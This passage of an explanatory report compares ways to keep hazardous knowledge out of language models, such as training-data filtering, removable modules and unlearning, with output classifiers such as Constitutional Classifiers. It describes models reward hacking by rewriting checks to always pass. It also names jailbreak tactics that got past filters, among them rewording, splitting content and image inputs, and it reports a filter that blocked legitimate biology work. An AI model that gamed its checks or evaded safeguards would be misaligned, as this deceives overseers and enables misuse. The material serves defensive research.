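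A simpler method, which trains one model on filtered data and then adds a small adapter for each subject, did nearly as well in this test. GRAM was better when several subjects were needed at once. Its four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and virology performance stayed the same with all four on, whereas combining the adapters made performance worse.

GRAM also kept out more of the unwanted capability when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same prediction error. With half the data unlabelled, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, while filtering and the adapters both scored 0.85. This again suggests absorption, although the labels were missing at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss the same kind of document repeatedly, such as papers that describe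 a hazard in unusual terms.

In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM performed about the same as filtering on the subjects it removed, and the gap between GRAM models and ordinary ones widened with size. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, because the researchers trained each of them only once. They also don't know how well the separation would hold up under the later training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. The company has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

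### Routing unwanted behaviour into an adapter

Keeping a behaviour out of a model is harder than keeping facts out. Other researchers had found that models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into toxic output than models trained on unfiltered data. When O'Brien and colleagues tested such filtered models, they found no consistent improvement in resistance to fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

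Models can also pick up unwanted behaviour after the main training run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. A developer can penalise cheating that a detector catches, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the detector misses.

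In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026), Ward, Hu and colleagues proposed using the detector to control which parameters each attempt updates, instead of what score it gets. Their method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to an existing model, one to keep and one to delete. When the detector flags an attempt, that attempt updates only the adapter that will be deleted. All other attempts update both. In most versions, the model also gets some practice with only the adapter it will keep, preferably on tasks where cheating is impossible.

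The researchers tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, using arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return both its solution and the code that checked it. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed or by removing the rule against reusing numbers. The detector caught only the first trick. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped using that trick but used the second in about 26% of attempts.

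With GRAFT, the model used the first trick in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were active. Deleting one adapter reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero. The model then solved puzzles honestly about 16 percentage points more often than before this training. With the same two adapters but no routing, cheating remained at about 22% after the deletion, so the adapters alone don't explain the result.

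In a second experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded attempts at coding tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of the cheating ones. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model trained with GRAFT never did, whereas a model trained on recordings with all the cheating ones removed cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, most methods produced little cheating, so the comparison was less informative. The researchers also trained only one model with each method.

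For GRAFT to work, the cheating its detector catches must resemble the cheating it misses. If the adapter learns nothing useful about the undetected kinds, they can remain in the model after the adapter is deleted. In six small test environments, catching some forms of cheating was enough to suppress the others, but the detectors in the reinforcement learning experiments followed simple rules with known blind spots. A model that cheats on nearly every attempt gets little practice at the real task. Deleting the adapter can also remove useful skills it learned.

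Absorption may not be the main reason GRAFT works. In the arithmetic puzzles, the model could already earn full marks with the trick the detector caught, so training put little pressure on it to discover the other tricks. Ward and colleagues also looked for the pattern Shilov and colleagues had found, in which unwanted examples mainly change the removable weights, but did not see a strong separation.

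### What these methods cost

The most immediate drawback of filtering is that it removes useful knowledge. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology filter from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the target documents, but that only 44% of what it flagged was on target, so more than half of the flagged material was harmless. O'Brien and colleagues consider this imprecision a solvable engineering problem, and the token-filtering results support them. But better labels can't help where vaccine researchers and weapon-makers use the same knowledge.

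Filtering a subject out of the training data could also make a model harder to control if the model no longer recognises what it should refuse to discuss. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, so the result depends on how the developer filters.

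Timing is a greater practical obstacle, because a developer who discovers after training that a subject is dangerous must either train a new model or fall back on unlearning. GRAM lets the developer decide later whether to remove a subject, but only if that subject had its own module from the start. Gradient ascent during training is more flexible because it can start partway through. Glarou and Jaggi found that starting it 60% of the way through training made relearning somewhat harder than starting at the beginning. However, they had filtered the data throughout, and the late start did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

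All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and most of the experiments used subjects such as medicine or Spanish as substitutes for hazardous knowledge. The trends with size are encouraging when each model is compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. But Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, larger filtered models still do better than smaller ones on the subjects that filtering was meant to remove.

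Some of that improvement probably comes from better grammar and general science, which help a model predict virology text without knowing much virology. But a capable model could also use general science to work out missing facts, a concern that Barez and colleagues raise about unlearning and Cloud and colleagues raise about filtering. Tests based on prediction error can't show whether a model could work out those facts, and the models in these experiments were probably too small for this ability to appear.

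## When does erasure protect better than filtering outputs?

Erasure protects better than an output filter when someone other than the developer has the model's weights, because that person can run the model without the filter. When the developer keeps the weights and serves the model online, a filter is usually the better first defence because it can block most harmful replies without removing useful knowledge from the model.

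### What an output filter needs

An output filter is usually a smaller language model that scores what the main model writes. If the score passes a threshold, the service withholds the reply or stops it partway. Many services also check the user's prompt the same way. A lower threshold stops more harmful replies but also more harmless ones.

The main model still contains everything it learned, so filtering protects only if every reply passes through the filter and the harm is recognisable in the text the filter receives.

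Either condition can fail. During one test of Anthropic's filters, an error in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged a reply. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes filters that worked normally on text but blocked none of 100 harmful items sent as images, because they received only text. They also blocked none of 200 harmless items, which confirms that they were not processing the images.

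### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained filters for Claude from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model wrote sample prompts and replies for each category, and the researchers had these translated, reworded and disguised to add variety. They then trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies.

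After each token, the reply classifier estimates how likely the whole reply is to be harmful. The service stops the reply as soon as this estimate passes the threshold. The service can't take back text that the user has already read, so the later part of training scores the classifier on its highest estimate so far.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets answers to nearly all questions in a forbidden area. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions, even when an answer counted with only half the detail of an unprotected model's. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

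A later version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test using jailbreak techniques left out of the training data, Claude blocked 14% of attempts on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes this increase as not statistically significant. Refusals of harmless chemistry questions rose more noticeably. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

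People can adapt to a defence in ways an automated test can't. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first-generation system found one universal jailbreak.

### A cheaper successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate prompt and reply classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. They then put a screening classifier that uses less compute in front of it, so that the exchange classifier had to check only suspicious exchanges. Finally, they replaced the screening classifier with a linear probe on Claude's activations.

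The probe costs almost nothing because the model has already computed the activations. On Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion weights. In the finished system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the two scores are then combined:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

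The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Added compute (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
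| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The final system saves a lot of compute. Anthropic estimates that it uses about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The gain in security is less certain because so few serious vulnerabilities were found. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 on average, with a roughly 12% chance of one or none. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Bounty hunters also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the previous design that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, but experts working outside the bounty found one with much effort and automated tools.

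Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But the older design refused only 0.073% in the comparison above, so most of that drop probably comes from different settings and training rather than the new architecture.

### When the developer serves the model

A developer who serves the model can update the filter for every user without changing the main model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such update. At Claude Fable 5's launch in June 2026, the company blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the August update reduced switches to the less capable model by about 85%.

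Undoing an overly broad erasure would have been harder, because the developer would have had to restore the model's original weights or retrain it on biology. Anthropic can also apply looser filters for verified life scientists while keeping strict ones for everyone else. An erased model has the same gaps for every customer, unless the developer keeps several versions or built the model with removable modules.

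The example also shows that a cautious filter can keep legitimate users from useful knowledge that remains in the model. Even after the update, Fable 5 passed on questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists still couldn't use it for much of their work. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said that such interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

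### When customers can fine-tune it

A customer who fine-tunes a model through an online service can restore erased knowledge, but fine-tuning doesn't alter a separate filter. The provider can therefore keep checking replies no matter how the customer has changed the model.

Fine-tuning may still make that filter less effective. It changes activations, so a probe trained on the original model could become unreliable, and a customer could train the model to write in ways that are absent from the filter's training data. Cunningham and colleagues tested for neither problem. A careful provider would test each customised model before serving it, and could also reapply the erasure, as McKinney and colleagues did with K-FADE.

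### When someone else has the weights

Erasure can protect better than output filtering when people have the model's weights, because they can run the model without the filter, leaving only the changes inside it. This follows from how the two defences work. The protection may still be weak, since a few steps of fine-tuning reverse most unlearning methods. Filtering the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, or using removable modules, as in GRAM, held up better.

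The main difference between published and stolen weights is that a company can plan what it publishes. It can remove dangerous knowledge from the version it releases, but a thief takes whatever is on the company's servers, which may be the full version that trusted customers use. Erasure protects against theft only if the company is willing to do without the knowledge too, or stores the full version more securely.

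Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* that unlearning may be pointless if someone already has a copy of the weights from before the unlearning.

### Direct comparisons on the same benchmarks

Thaker and colleagues asked whether simple prompts and filters could match unlearning on the usual benchmarks. They assumed users could only send ordinary questions and would not try to get around the defence.

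On TOFU, their output filter used a second model to check whether a reply contained information about any of the authors to be forgotten. With GPT-4, the filter blocked between 92% and 98% of replies about those authors, depending on how many there were, and almost never blocked other replies. A small Llama 2 model did much worse. With ten authors to forget, it blocked nearly everything, so the system correctly answered only 9.9% of questions about the remaining authors.

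A plain search for the authors' names did about as well as GPT-4. This result reflects how TOFU's questions are written more than how well filters work, since nearly every question names exactly one author. Someone who described an author without using the name would get past the search.

WMDP answers are single letters, which give an output filter no content to check, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the questions instead. They used a small Llama 2 model to judge whether each question would suit a general college exam. If it would not, they instructed the main model to give a random wrong answer.

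| Defence | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU virology | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 44.0% | 52.4% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 57.1% |
| Question filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 48.2% | 56.6% |

The filter lowered the biology score by only half as much as RMU did, but it preserved most of the model's ordinary virology knowledge, whereas RMU left the model guessing on those questions. The filter also beat RMU by about ten points in chemistry, but that comparison isn't fair because RMU had not been applied to chemistry.

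A newer filter did far better on the same benchmark. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, group the forget set by meaning and use a language model to write a short refusal rule for each group. Their system measures how close each question is to the nearest groups. It answers distant questions immediately and passes close ones to a language model, which uses the rules to decide whether to refuse. The distance check reduced the share of MMLU questions refused from 27.4% to 3.1%.

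They compared it with unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. The developer had to remove biology, then cybersecurity, then chemistry.

| Defence | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 42.0% | 51.5% | 60.6% |
| NPO | 27.9% | 26.1% | 28.8% | 31.5% |
| RMU | 29.3% | 27.7% | 25.5% | 26.4% |
| LUNAR | 28.1% | 26.9% | 24.8% | 27.8% |
| O³, designed for repeated unlearning | 25.6% | 26.7% | 23.2% | 49.8% |
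| ICCU as a filter | 25.6% | 25.4% | 27.5% | 60.6% |

The filter lowered WMDP scores about as much as unlearning did, with no loss on MMLU. But the test favoured the filter in two ways. Pan and Wang seem to have written its rules from WMDP's own questions, since the sizes of their forget sets match the benchmark's, so the filter was already fitted to the questions it had to block. The unlearning methods also did unusually badly. RMU lowered MMLU by less than a point in tests by McKinney and colleagues but by 34 points in this one, probably in part because the developer applied it three times in a row.

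Pan and Wang also reran Thaker and colleagues' approach of asking a model whether a question belongs to the forbidden subject. With Llama 3 8B, this approach caught only 39.5% of the biology questions and wrongly refused 14.5% of MMLU questions.

Filters can fail on translated questions, as unlearning can. On TOFU, a linear classifier caught every English question about 20 authors but only 11.3% of the same questions in Russian. ICCU caught 94.5% of the Russian questions because it compares questions using a multilingual model. It also kept working when Pan and Wang added two well-known kinds of jailbreak wording. They acknowledge that the knowledge remains in the weights, so these results apply only to a hosted model.

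### Facts supplied in the prompt

Even perfect erasure can't stop a model from using what it reads in a prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Suppose a developer removes everything a model learned about tigers so that it can never reason about them. The model must still know about cats, which it is allowed to discuss, and about stripes, which it needs for zebras. A user can then define a tiger as a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

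If M is the original model and M′ the unlearned one, the claim is that for some added text,

M′(added text + question) ≈ M(question).

The argument also applies to a model trained without any text about tigers. No unlearning method can do better than that model, so better unlearning wouldn't solve the problem. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to control what a model does will still need filters.

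Their paper makes a conceptual argument without experiments. The best evidence for the argument is the *Deep Ignorance* finding that models trained on filtered data could still use a paper's abstract included in the prompt.

How much this matters depends on what the user has to supply. Someone who must paste in a complete procedure already has it, and the model adds only explanation. Sharma and colleagues worry most about people without training, who can't check scientific claims and would need reliable help with many steps. These people may not know which facts are missing, so erasure would make the model less useful to them even if an expert could easily fill the gaps.

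That reply is weaker when the model has a search tool, because the tool can put the missing facts into the prompt even if the user doesn't know what to look for. It is also weaker for models that reason better, since they need fewer hints. Barez and colleagues add that removing one synthesis route could lead a model to a harmful alternative that nobody thought to test.

A filter has an advantage here because it can check the supplied facts as well as the reply. However, Shumailov and colleagues note that a malicious user may learn from a refusal which information is worth pursuing.

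### Harm spread over harmless answers

A filter that judges each answer separately may also miss a dangerous project made up of many questions that a student or scientist could reasonably ask. Anthropic warns in its account of Fable 5 that capable attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

In the first test of Constitutional Classifiers, two strategies were common among the most successful reports. One was to reword a harmful question so that it looked harmless. The other was to get very long answers, which scored well on the graders' checklist partly because they covered so much. Sharma and colleagues therefore think many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest.

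Later attackers split harmful content into pieces or disguised it within a single exchange. A filter can detect this more easily if it reads the prompt and reply together, and the disguise also makes the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce capability less. Reading a whole exchange doesn't help when the pieces are in separate conversations or come from different accounts.

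A filter that misses some harmful answers matters less if a project needs all of them. If each of ten steps has an independent 60% chance of yielding a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that imperfect filters could still greatly reduce the risk, but they stress that the model is only an illustration. An attacker who can try again or already knows some of the steps would do much better.

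Erasure doesn't solve this problem, because the harmless answers are exactly what the developer wants the model to keep.

### How much does a combination help?

The following numbers are invented. A hosted model receives 1,000 harmful requests. The filter alone would miss 5% of them, and the erasure alone would fail on 20%. A request succeeds only if both defences fail, so

P(both fail) = P(filter misses) × P(erasure fails, given that the filter misses).

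The filter misses 50 requests. The erasure's failure rate on those 50 is what matters, and it may be very different from its average over all 1,000.

| How the failures overlap | Erasure fails on the 50 missed requests | Requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 10 |
| Partly overlapping | 60% | 30 |
| Completely overlapping | 100% | 50 |

If the filter and the erasure fail independently, adding erasure cuts the number of successful requests from 50 to 10. If the erasure fails on all 50 requests that the filter misses, adding it blocks none of them, even though it fails on only 200 of the 1,000 requests overall. An attacker who has the weights can remove the filter, so 200 requests succeed immediately. More will succeed if fine-tuning restores the erased knowledge.

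Repeated attempts also reduce the benefit. Even at the 1% success rate of the independent case, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The combination delays an attacker who can keep trying but is unlikely to stop them.

Real defences probably fall between these extremes. A harmful project split into ordinary questions could get past both erasure and filtering. So could translated questions, since unlearning and simple filters both tend to weaken outside English. The case for combining the two methods is stronger when the prompt supplies the facts, because this defeats erasure but leaves the facts visible to a filter.

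The best measurements of combined defences come from combinations of filters. In a sample of prompts from Anthropic's first bounty, 14% of attacks succeeded against Claude without classifiers. A prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding a reply classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than scores from two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier blocked more attacks. Defences that use different information therefore seem to make more independent mistakes, although neither team measured how much a filter's mistakes overlap with those of erasure.

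Erasure and output filtering can also interfere with each other. Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures may interact in unexpected ways and that the resulting reductions in model performance can add up. For instance, erasure that hides a dangerous subject from linear probes could disable a filter that relies on such a probe. Developers should test the two together.

### Choosing a first defence

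Unwanted habits and private data need separate treatment because blocking a reply often doesn't solve the problem. If a model asks too many clarifying questions, a filter can stop the question but can't supply the missing answer, so changing the model is the more direct remedy. Developers may also want to monitor habits that could do serious damage. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI checks all tool use by customers of its GPT-6 Astra model for signs of misaligned behaviour, which takes significant compute.

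A person whose private data is in a model usually wants the company to delete it, and a filter leaves it there. The filter may also need a list of the people it protects. Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because the target is a set of identifiable records rather than a broad ability. They add that the law treats deletion as all or nothing, whereas existing checks can show only that it probably worked. Thaker and colleagues suggest using prompts to hide the data until the company can change the model.

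| Situation | Better first defence | Reason | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Filter on prompts and replies | The developer can update it quickly and keep useful knowledge | Fairly strong, but mostly from the developer's own tests |
| Fine-tuning service | Filter, with a new test and a repeated edit after each customer's training | Fine-tuning can undo erasure but can't remove a separate filter | Moderate for repeating the edit, weak for filters on fine-tuned models |
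| Open weights | Keeping the material out during training | Users can run the model without a filter, and most later edits are easy to reverse | Strong that filters fail, moderate that the alternative lasts |
| Stolen weights | Keeping the material out, or storing the full version separately | The thief gets the weights without the filter | Strong that filters fail, weak for protecting leading models |
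| Unwanted habit | Changing the model | A filter can block a bad reply but can't produce a good one | Limited to small experiments on a few habits |
| Private data | Retraining without the data, or unlearning if that costs too much | The aim is deletion, and a filter leaves the data in place | Strong for retraining, weak for unlearning |
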